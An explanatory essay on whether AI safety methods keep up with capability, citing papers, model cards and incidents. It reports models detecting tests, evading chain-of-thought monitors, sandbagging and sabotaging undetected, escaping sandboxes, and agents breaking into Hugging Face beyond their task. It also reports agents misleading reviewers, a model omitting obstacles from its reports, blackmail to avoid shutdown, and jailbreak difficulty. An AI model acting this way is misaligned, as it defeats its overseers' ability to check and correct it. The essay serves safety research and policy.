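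In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and run cleanly only during them, so cars that passed still polluted on the road.

An AI system could come to behave well only in the situations that developers check, even if nobody programs it to do so. Training rewards good behaviour in those situations, so such a system earns the same reward as one that behaves well everywhere. Only the system that behaves well everywhere is robustly safe, but its test scores may be no better.

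AI models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The paper also reports that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to misbehave. A good result on such a test is therefore weak evidence of what a system will do when it isn't being tested.

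### Why capability is easier to measure

Larger computers have produced better AI for more than a decade. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) treats most new algorithms as discoveries made in the course of scaling up, because the researchers who find them tend to have the most computing power. But he also calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments and says the results sometimes surprise the company. A developer can be fairly sure that the next model will be better without knowing what new abilities it will have, and safety depends on those abilities.

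The trend could also weaken. Chan and colleagues say the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Developers already rely more on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding. That may keep capability growing, but it favours skills with clear right answers. Pachocki says current training generally improves easy-to-measure abilities faster than others.

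Safety is hard to measure partly because the worst failures should be rare. Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of its tasks. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

To be 95% confident that a system's chance of failing at a task is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure. If the system did ten million tasks a day, it could still fail ten times a day. The tests would also have to resemble real use, which keeps changing as people give AI new tools and jobs.

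Some safety measures also stop working if developers train models to satisfy them. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. OpenAI reads this reasoning for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't, but tries not to reward or punish it, because a model punished for suspicious thoughts might learn to leave them out and act just as before. Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this check less and less, because models now mix their reasoning with messages that developers do have to supervise, have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

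Still, developers can measure progress on known problems, for example by counting how often a model helps with a dangerous request, and Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor. But they have no single score that improves with investment and also predicts how a model will behave in situations nobody has tried.

### What human feedback teaches

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then use people's judgements to make it more helpful, with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

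1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person chooses the better one.
2. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. They train the first model further, so that it writes answers with higher scores.

In the usual version, if answers A and B score *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*r*ᵦ − *r*ₐ)).

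A reward model scores answers to estimate which ones people will prefer. If answers A and B have equal scores, the estimated chance that people prefer A is 50%, and if A scores two points more, it is 88%. These scores match quality only when people can judge quality. If reviewers can't find the flaw in a bridge design, a convincing but flawed design earns as much reward as a sound one, and may earn more if it looks better.

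RLHF works well for everyday requests, which most people can judge. It works less well when the model is more skilled than the person judging it, a problem that Anthropic compared to a novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Companies now usually have AI systems do the judging, by checking a model's actions against a written statement of how it should behave. This is cheaper, and a capable AI judge may notice things that a person would miss. But developers then need to know that the judge is reliable, and Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved challenge.

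Some AI work doesn't get harder to judge as systems improve. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof no matter how capable its author is. Nobody has a similar checker for a business strategy, or for a research plan meant to make the next AI system safe.

### From today's systems to stronger ones

Even a perfect judge can only assess behaviour in situations that come up during training. Pachocki calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment, because smarter systems will work in settings less and less like the ones they trained in. He describes two main kinds of alignment training, which fail in different ways.

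One safety method rewards good behaviour while the system learns to achieve goals. It works well on average but may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki says the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but went beyond their assigned task in other ways, against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

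The other kind of training uses examples of good conduct, or strengthens the well-behaved characters that a model has already learned from human writing. Its effects can fade if developers then train the model hard enough on difficult goals. The model's reasoning may still sound principled but serve to justify whatever achieves the goal.

Some problems may not appear in weaker systems. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that certain failures might arise only once AI can understand its place in the world, deceive people or form strategies that people can't follow. It added that, until very powerful systems exist, a world where safety is unsolvable might look like one where it is easy. This possibility is serious, but the argument is hard to test because good results today would fit either world.

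In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn so little about dangerous models from the ones they had. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can act, deceive and cheat, so he thinks research on them is extremely informative. But if he is right about the models of 2023, today's models may reveal just as little about those of 2029.

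Some researchers think existing methods will be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes one, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative work. In a second essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, but agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. The two differ over how far that success will carry over to stronger systems.

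### How much can change while a method matures

Before a new safety method is useful, researchers have to develop it, test it, build it into training and find out how it fails. Suppose, as an illustration, that this takes 18 months and that a system's time horizon is 16 hours at the start.

| Time horizon doubles every | Growth in 18 months | Horizon after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | About 6-fold | 95 hours, or over two working weeks |
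| 4 months | About 23-fold | 360 hours, or nine working weeks |
| 3 months | 64-fold | 1,020 hours, or about half a working year |

The seven-month doubling time comes from METR's long-run trend, and later measurements give about four months. Chan and colleagues use three months, based on METR's figures since 2024. With a four-month doubling time, developers would have to finish the method in about ten months to keep growth to sixfold.

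A safety method can keep working as time horizons grow. For example, a good way of stopping an AI system from stealing passwords might work just as well in a nine-week job as in a two-day one. The growth matters if longer jobs bring new situations, or if the system becomes too capable for its judges to assess. The table therefore makes the earlier premises more urgent, but the argument still depends on them.

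AI could also shorten the 18 months. If AI did the research instantly, but people still had to use the result for nine months before they trusted it, the horizon would grow nearly fivefold in that time if it doubled every four months. Chan and colleagues accept that AI might speed up safety research, but they expect it to speed up some dangers more than the defences. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and administer vaccines. In computer security, attack and defence might keep pace with each other.

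The remaining option is to slow capability growth. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on work such as alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. In a post reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model to improve security and alignment. The delay was at least six weeks, or about a thirteenth of the 18 months in the illustration.

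### When a failure can't be undone

If developers could correct every failure afterwards, late safety methods would be harmful but not disastrous. The argument for extreme danger therefore depends heavily on the last premise, that some failures can't be corrected.

A failure could become permanent if a system kept running on computers its developers didn't control, or if it influenced the training of its successors. Pistillo and colleagues call the second possibility a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned system doing AI research could corrupt the training data for the next model or sabotage the tests that would reveal the problem. Each new model would then inherit the fault and be more capable than the one before.

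Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely. In September 2026 he said he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). His change of mind is notable because he didn't start out as a pessimist, but it doesn't show how the loss of control would happen.

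In September 2026, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. By September 2027, it should be easier to tell whether he was right about what AI can do, even if no such attack has happened.

So far, developers have been able to correct failures after they happened. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could investigate what its agents had done and change how it trained them. That is encouraging, but it depended on the agents being unable to continue once people intervened. More capable systems might be able to continue, though nobody has shown how much more capable they would have to be.

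Developers might also have to decide whether to deploy a system without knowing whether their safety methods work. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older forum post, predicts that the evidence on this will be fairly ambiguous by the time superhuman AI is ready. Developers would then have to either gamble on deploying the system or hold it back, and the post warns that "ambiguity could be fatal".

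### How safety came to boilers, aeroplanes and factories

Safety laws often came decades after earlier technologies too. Robert Fulton's steamboat began carrying passengers in New York in 1807. After many deadly boiler explosions, Congress passed an inspection law in 1838. Boilers kept exploding, so it passed a much stricter law in 1852. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under a 1926 law. Cotton mills spread in Britain from the 1770s, but Parliament didn't create a professional factory inspectorate until 1833 or require guards on dangerous machinery until 1844.

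In each case, people used the technology for decades before they had effective rules, and accidents showed them what the rules should cover. Amodei similarly thinks, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that detailed AI laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the most important risks, because nobody knew what form those risks would take. He now compares AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wants an agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration to be able to block unsafe models.

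But boilers had safety valves long before 1838. The delay came at least partly from owners who didn't use known methods and a government that didn't require them to. So this history is better evidence that societies are slow to adopt safety methods than that engineers are slow to invent them, whereas the claim about AI is that the methods don't exist yet.

The comparison with boilers also weakens because an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a boiler is equally strong whether or not an inspector is watching. Lawmakers in 1852 could learn from the failure of the 1838 law because boilers were still similar enough, but AI may go through several generations while a legislature debates one bill. A boiler explosion killed people nearby, and everyone else could learn from the wreck. Amodei thinks the most powerful AI may eventually be less like aeroplanes than like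 nuclear material that someone could make into a weapon, a threat to humanity as a whole. If so, it would be dangerous to wait for accidents to show what the rules should cover.

### Whether capability and safety can be separated

Much of the research serves both safety and capability, so the two are not entirely separate efforts. RLHF made language models better behaved and also turned them into products that people wanted to use. Anthropic has acknowledged the debate over whether RLHF was "really" safety research, and thinks it was, because later safety methods depended on it. Pachocki says OpenAI's progress on alignment has been "very intertwined" with general progress. For example, OpenAI could read a model's chain of thought only after it had built models that reason in words.

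This is a good objection to comparing safety and capability by counting papers or researchers. It also complicates slowing down, because stopping capability work could stop some safety work.

The safety gap is the distance between what AI systems can do and what existing methods can reliably ensure about how they behave. It can grow even if every advance in safety also improves capability, because many advances in capability add nothing to safety. Similarly, better brakes are arguably part of a car's performance because they let people drive faster, but a driver can still be going too fast to stop in time.

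Anthropic also distinguishes training AI to behave well from checking whether the training worked. Companies have a commercial reason to do the training, because it often makes a better product. Checking may show only that a product isn't ready to sell. If safety methods do fall behind, the methods for checking will probably fall behind first, and companies could then have systems that behave well in almost every test without knowing whether they are robustly safe.

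## Why safety methods might keep up

Developers might not need much more than the safety methods they already have. In 2023, Anthropic described three scenarios for how hard advanced AI could be to make safe:

- In the optimistic scenario, existing methods such as RLHF are already largely sufficient, and a catastrophic safety failure is very unlikely. The main dangers are misuse and social disruption.
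- In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but enough focused scientific and engineering work can prevent it.
- In the pessimistic scenario, safety is essentially unsolvable. People can't control a system much more capable than themselves, so nobody should build one.

To find out which scenario was true, Anthropic planned to develop better ways of making AI safe and of measuring how safe it is. If the safety methods kept failing, that would be a key sign of the pessimistic scenario, and the measurements would help convince everyone else. Success would be weaker evidence against that scenario, because an unsolvable problem might look easy until very powerful AI exists.

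Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, uses a finer scale of difficulty from his Anthropic colleague Chris Olah. It runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, an unsolved question in mathematics. Hubinger thinks alignment is no harder than the steam engine if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect. He also thinks the evidence so far does little to rule out that it is as hard as the Apollo programme.

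### Each generation behaves better

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, was getting nervous in early 2025. Developers had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning, and some of the resulting models cheated on programming tests or lied often. By January 2026, when he published *Alignment is not solved*, he was more optimistic than he had ever been.

Leike's main evidence came from automated audits. An AI auditor puts a model in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. Another model then judges the transcript. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude 4 models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike also found that simple fixes were very effective. Some extra training material nearly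 eliminated one group of failures, which included blackmail to avoid shutdown.

When Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, the model became both less aware of them and less misaligned. This is good evidence that the improvement in alignment isn't just better recognition of tests, but only for one model. Leike said he couldn't speak for other companies' models, and he was writing about six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

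Customers don't want an agent that cheats, and Anthropic suggested in 2023 that developers might invest more in alignment research if it made models more valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, think commercial incentives make products safer in some industries but not others. When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers immediately. Harm from social media is much harder to trace, and competition between platforms has rewarded more aggressive recommendations. They expect some uses of AI to resemble vehicles and others to resemble social media. An agent that deletes a customer's files is like a faulty car, but a chatbot that gradually flatters people into bad decisions is more like social media.

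Markets are also poor at rewarding protection against rare disasters that would mostly harm other people. According to Transformer, the AI researcher Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. He doesn't expect them to do so without regulation.

Hubinger's objection is that developers have so far fixed only the failures they could see. Models wrote down their bad intentions or misbehaved in staged situations. He worries most about training AI to pursue long-term goals in the world, such as running a company:

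1. This training rewards gaining money, influence and power, because they help with almost any long-term goal.
2. Enough of it could produce a system that consistently pursues goals of its own.
3. Such a system would have a reason to behave well in training, so that developers didn't change its goals.
4. Training would then reward its good behaviour and leave its goals alone.

In early 2024, he gave this a 20–25% chance of becoming a catastrophic problem. Developers had done little training of this kind by late 2025, so that year's audits are weak evidence about it.

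Leike agrees that aligning AI is still in "easy mode", because people can read and understand what models produce. But he argues that people only need a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to align superhuman systems for them.

### Understanding what people mean

Language models learn from human writing, and Garriga-Alonso, the researcher who quit his AI safety job, says this gives them a fairly innate understanding of human values. People used to worry that AI might never understand what they want, and in 2019 Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun debated whether it could. Systems such as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against themselves, and it wasn't clear how anyone could teach them human values.

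Some failures become less likely as AI systems get better at understanding what people mean. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a system that took its orders too literally would never be trusted with important decisions.

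But a system can understand what people want without acting on it, as fraudsters do. A system that understands its developers well may also be better at predicting what they will check. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem, since AI can also help to detect it and developers can look inside a model. Hubinger also sees promise in looking inside models. A more capable model may be better at acting aligned during a test, but it isn't clear that it would be better at hiding its thoughts while doing so. That is a good reason to invest in interpretability, though it doesn't show that the methods will be ready in time.

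### AI that does safety research

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, describes a period of "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", when AI could do most remote jobs, including research, and people could still roughly follow its work. He thought adequate safeguards for superhuman AI would be likely only if AI greatly accelerated safety research during this period. Leike had given a reason for optimism in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that for many tasks, including alignment research, it is easier to evaluate work than to produce it.

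Researchers have begun to test the idea. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and political bias with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that their agents beat human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner published a broader experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later retitled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which describes the result better. They chose ten failures that public tests already measure.

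| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
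| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small open model, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results and tried again. They couldn't copy good behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and a method didn't count if it significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

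The score measures how far a method moves a model towards perfect marks:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

A model that improves from 40% to 85% has gained 45 of a possible 60 points, so the method scores 75%. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from several tests with a geometric mean. Scores of 80% and 20% therefore gave 40% overall, and a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall.

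The agents improved results on all ten failures, with scores from 26% to 96%, according to Anthropic's summary. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each and proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents' best methods scored 85%, compared with an average of 20% across six people, but the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal.

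Anthropic doesn't call this a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing the results and the people couldn't. Chen and colleagues add that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. If an evaluator scored 150 equally good methods with a typical random error of three points, the top one would look about eight points better than it was.

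An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours each therefore cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours, although this leaves out the cost of training the models.

Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. They may no longer need that kind of guidance, but they had all read the human literature first. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique. In two extra runs, the agents could proceed only with ideas that another model judged novel. The winning ideas were rated more novel than the human ones, but one did better in a separate audit and the other did worse. The experiment is much better evidence that AI can apply and improve known methods than that it can invent important new ones.

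Another test was closer to how a developer might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, its best attempt, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But Opus 4.8 is just two points ahead of Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the test provides little evidence about whether AI could align a much stronger successor. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would last through much more reinforcement learning.

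### Failures that nobody has measured

The agents need a test score to improve, and some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation will have, and building tools that could turn a few examples of a new failure into a test. Both ideas could help, but so far they are only proposals.

Some failures may also take much longer to observe. Five agents can try 150 methods in two days if each trial takes half an hour, but they would need three months if each trial took three days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Automated research would then help least with long jobs, where better safety methods are most urgent.

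Even if AI agents greatly sped up safety research, the safety gap wouldn't necessarily narrow, because companies use the same agents to build more capable models. If both kinds of research went twice as fast, developers would do as much safety research as before for each advance in capability, but they would have half as long to find out how their methods worked in practice.

### Whether people can trust the research

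AI could also produce safety research that looks convincing and is wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this could happen even if the AI wasn't trying to sabotage anything. Anyone can check whether a program runs, but deciding whether a result from today's models will apply to the next one takes judgement, which people often get wrong. If developers train AI researchers on human approval, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people don't notice.

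Combining many studies makes this harder. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if they are wrong only when an assumption they all share is false, and that assumption has a 30% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 30%. AI researchers with the same training could easily share such an assumption. Physicists once assumed that light travelled through a medium called the ether, and eventually gave up the idea because experiments contradicted it. A developer who wrongly clears a dangerous AI system might discover the mistake only after releasing it.

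Chen and colleagues chose problems with clear tests partly to avoid this difficulty, so their results don't answer the objection. They looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of those cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 also did the checking, so it may have missed some cheating for the same reasons that the agents cheated.

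Leike replies that researchers can already measure progress on many alignment problems, and can understand the work of a human-level AI researcher because it is in their own field. They could also ask AI to repeat important experiments many times. This would catch chance errors, but not necessarily a mistake shared by every run. Leike also admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard tasks that require judgement, despite focusing on them for much of 2025.

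Carlsmith (2025) argues more convincingly in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that developers could first use AI for experiments, many of them on better ways to check AI research, and then use what they learn to automate the harder parts of alignment research. This order seems sensible, but it takes time. Hubinger supports automating alignment research but warns that companies in a race might not have that time.

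### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so the model often lacks the information needed to refuse only the harmful requests. Email filters and secure browsers can block the fraud no matter who wrote the message. Companies that make synthetic DNA can also screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether or not the customer used AI.

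*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in May 2026, favours resilience over nonproliferation. Resilience is society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it, while nonproliferation restricts who can build or obtain powerful models. The paper argues that nonproliferation depends on a single barrier, and that openly available models are only months behind the best ones. It compares AI with earlier tools that found software flaws far faster than unaided people could. Anyone could download these tools, and they became an important part of defence.

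They would use many of the same defences against misaligned AI but consider a catastrophe from misalignment speculative, because the true risk might be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers thought had a 2% chance of hitting Earth until further observations settled the question. The comparison only partly helps, because an asteroid stays the same while people study it, whereas developers keep replacing AI systems with more capable ones. Reassuring evidence about one system may not settle the question for the next.

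Outside defences also take time to build. According to Nguyen, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The Idaho National Laboratory warns that energy, water and healthcare organisations are among the most exposed to sabotage, but have strong short-term reasons to keep their systems connected. They put off investing in resilience because its value is nearly impossible to measure until they need it.

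In his slides on preparing for catastrophic risks, Narayanan writes, "We have work to do but we're on track." That is hard to reconcile with the May essay, in which he and Kapoor call government action on resilience "underwhelming" and say that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They also acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. A hospital has to go through that process even to adopt a better defence. Slow diffusion may give society more time to adjust to AI's economic effects, but it also delays defences like these.

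Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions would gain a few months at most, so governments should urgently invest in resilience. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. This could work well for software flaws, if the makers of important programs used those months to fix them. Testing before release would help much less against a system that corrupted the training of its own successor, because the damage would happen inside the company before there was a new model to release.

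## What tests and incidents show about the safety gap

To tell whether the safety gap is widening or closing, someone has to measure both safety and capability at two or more dates. A model that passes its tests doesn't show that the gap is closing, and a serious failure doesn't show that it is widening, because similar failures may have been just as common a year earlier.

The total amount of misbehaviour also depends on how many tasks AI systems do. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one, but people give it ten times as many tasks, the total rises fivefold.

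Many safety tests partly measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general knowledge and reasoning. On many of the benchmarks, the scores closely followed general capability and the computing power used in training. A test of whether a model gives true answers, for example, partly measures how much it knows. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The paper proposed restricting "AI safety" to research goals that people can measure separately from capability.

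Resistance to attack seems to meet that standard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, used results from a public competition in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave. Differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted (R² = 0.097). Resistance is therefore worth tracking separately, and developers can't expect it to improve just because their models become more capable.

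### How much work it takes to defeat a safeguard

AI companies try to stop people from using their models for crimes such as making biological weapons. They train models to refuse such requests and run separate programs that check conversations. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets round these defences for many different harmful requests.

The UK AI Security Institute tested the defences against biological misuse in two leading AI systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the first system. The second took an expert over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required inventing a new jailbreak.

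A fortyfold increase in six months amounts to a doubling about every five weeks. Over a similar period, the length of cybersecurity task that AI could complete doubled roughly every eight months. On these figures, safeguards improved much faster than capability, but two systems are too few to establish a trend, and companies have defended biology more heavily than almost anything else. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that jailbreaking the same model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

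The Institute had also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours to find would put off a curious amateur, who would probably need much longer, but a determined specialist could find it in a day. Developers of openly available models have a harder problem, since anyone who downloads a model can easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. These models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so better safeguards on closed models may delay a danger by only that long.

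Both sources attribute the progress to effort and investment, which is encouraging because companies can choose to invest more. It would help to know how much they spend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions the "significant compute cost" of monitoring the model whenever customers let it use tools, but gives no figure, so outsiders can't compare it with the compute used to make the model more capable.

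### Improvements from one model to the next

Developers also report that the models themselves behave better. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope and resisting jailbreaks.

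Anthropic has comparable figures for several models from more than 1,800 scenarios run in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to contain an AI system. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists how often each model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox.

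| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at the start of September and Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks later. Between the two releases, the rate at which the model reached outside the sandbox fell nearly sevenfold, while the model became much better at finding software flaws. This is some of the best public evidence that safety can improve faster than capability, at least for one kind of misbehaviour that developers already know about. Mythos 5.2 still reached outside the sandbox in more than 50 scenarios.

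OpenAI's progress was less steady. In late September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at staying within scope. A newer version can therefore lose an improvement that its predecessor had, though in this case testing caught the problem before release.

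GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI compensated by adjusting which requests the model refused. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" for the ability to improve AI, and by definition the safety gap widens when capability rises but safety scores stay the same.

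An outside test also complicates OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with Sol. According to Forkast, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could attack software suppliers in simulated environments. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, Astra completed such attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, without being asked to. Astra may have been more willing to attack, or Sol may have tried just as often but failed more. Completed attacks depend on both willingness and skill, so a more capable model can look less aligned. *Safetywashing* described the reverse problem. The harm to a real victim would be much the same either way, but the explanation affects what developers need to fix.

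### Models that notice the test

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as likely tests. If it detects 20% of its tests, it will misbehave in 8% of all its tests. If its successor behaves the same way but detects 80% of its tests, the measured rate falls to 2%, even though behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

Several recent models seem to notice tests often. Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast, and OpenAI saw more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. However, when the UK AI Security Institute reviewed over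 2,700 transcripts from its earlier tests, it found only a few cases of a model noticing the test and acting differently. The methods differ too much for these results to form a single trend, but comparisons between successive models suggest that awareness is rising.

Models recognising the test could therefore explain some of the fall in sandbox escapes. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Mythos 5.2 voiced more suspicion than Opus 5.5 but escaped at nearly the same rate. Anthropic also relies on other evidence, including monitoring during training and reviews of how its own staff use the models.

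Unlike in the example above, test awareness may sometimes make a model look worse than it is. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* describes an OpenAI post of 3 December on how the company measures alignment. OpenAI had studied "metagaming", in which a model thinks about how people are testing or scoring it. Models that did more of this obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. Perhaps they treated the warning in a test as part of a puzzle, in which case the tests understated how well they obey warnings in real work.

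OpenAI responds by combining fixed tests with observation of real use and with AI auditors that search for failures. Fixed tests let it compare model generations, but they cover only known problems. Auditors can find new problems, but their findings depend on their methods and resources and don't show how common a problem is. Observing real use avoids artificial settings, but a company can't safely wait to see whether a catastrophic failure occurs.

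### Reasoning that is harder to read

If tests of behaviour become less reliable, developers can still read a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI acknowledged that this was harder with GPT-6 Astra than with Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade their monitors, it could sandbag (deliberately do badly on tests) without being detected. It could also sometimes commit sabotage without being caught by OpenAI's internal monitors.

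These results mostly show what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI stresses that it broke fewer restrictions than Sol in ordinary tests. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text. But monitoring is partly a backup in case developers are wrong about a model's intentions, and it is less useful if the model can evade it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, and the two reports came out eleven weeks apart.

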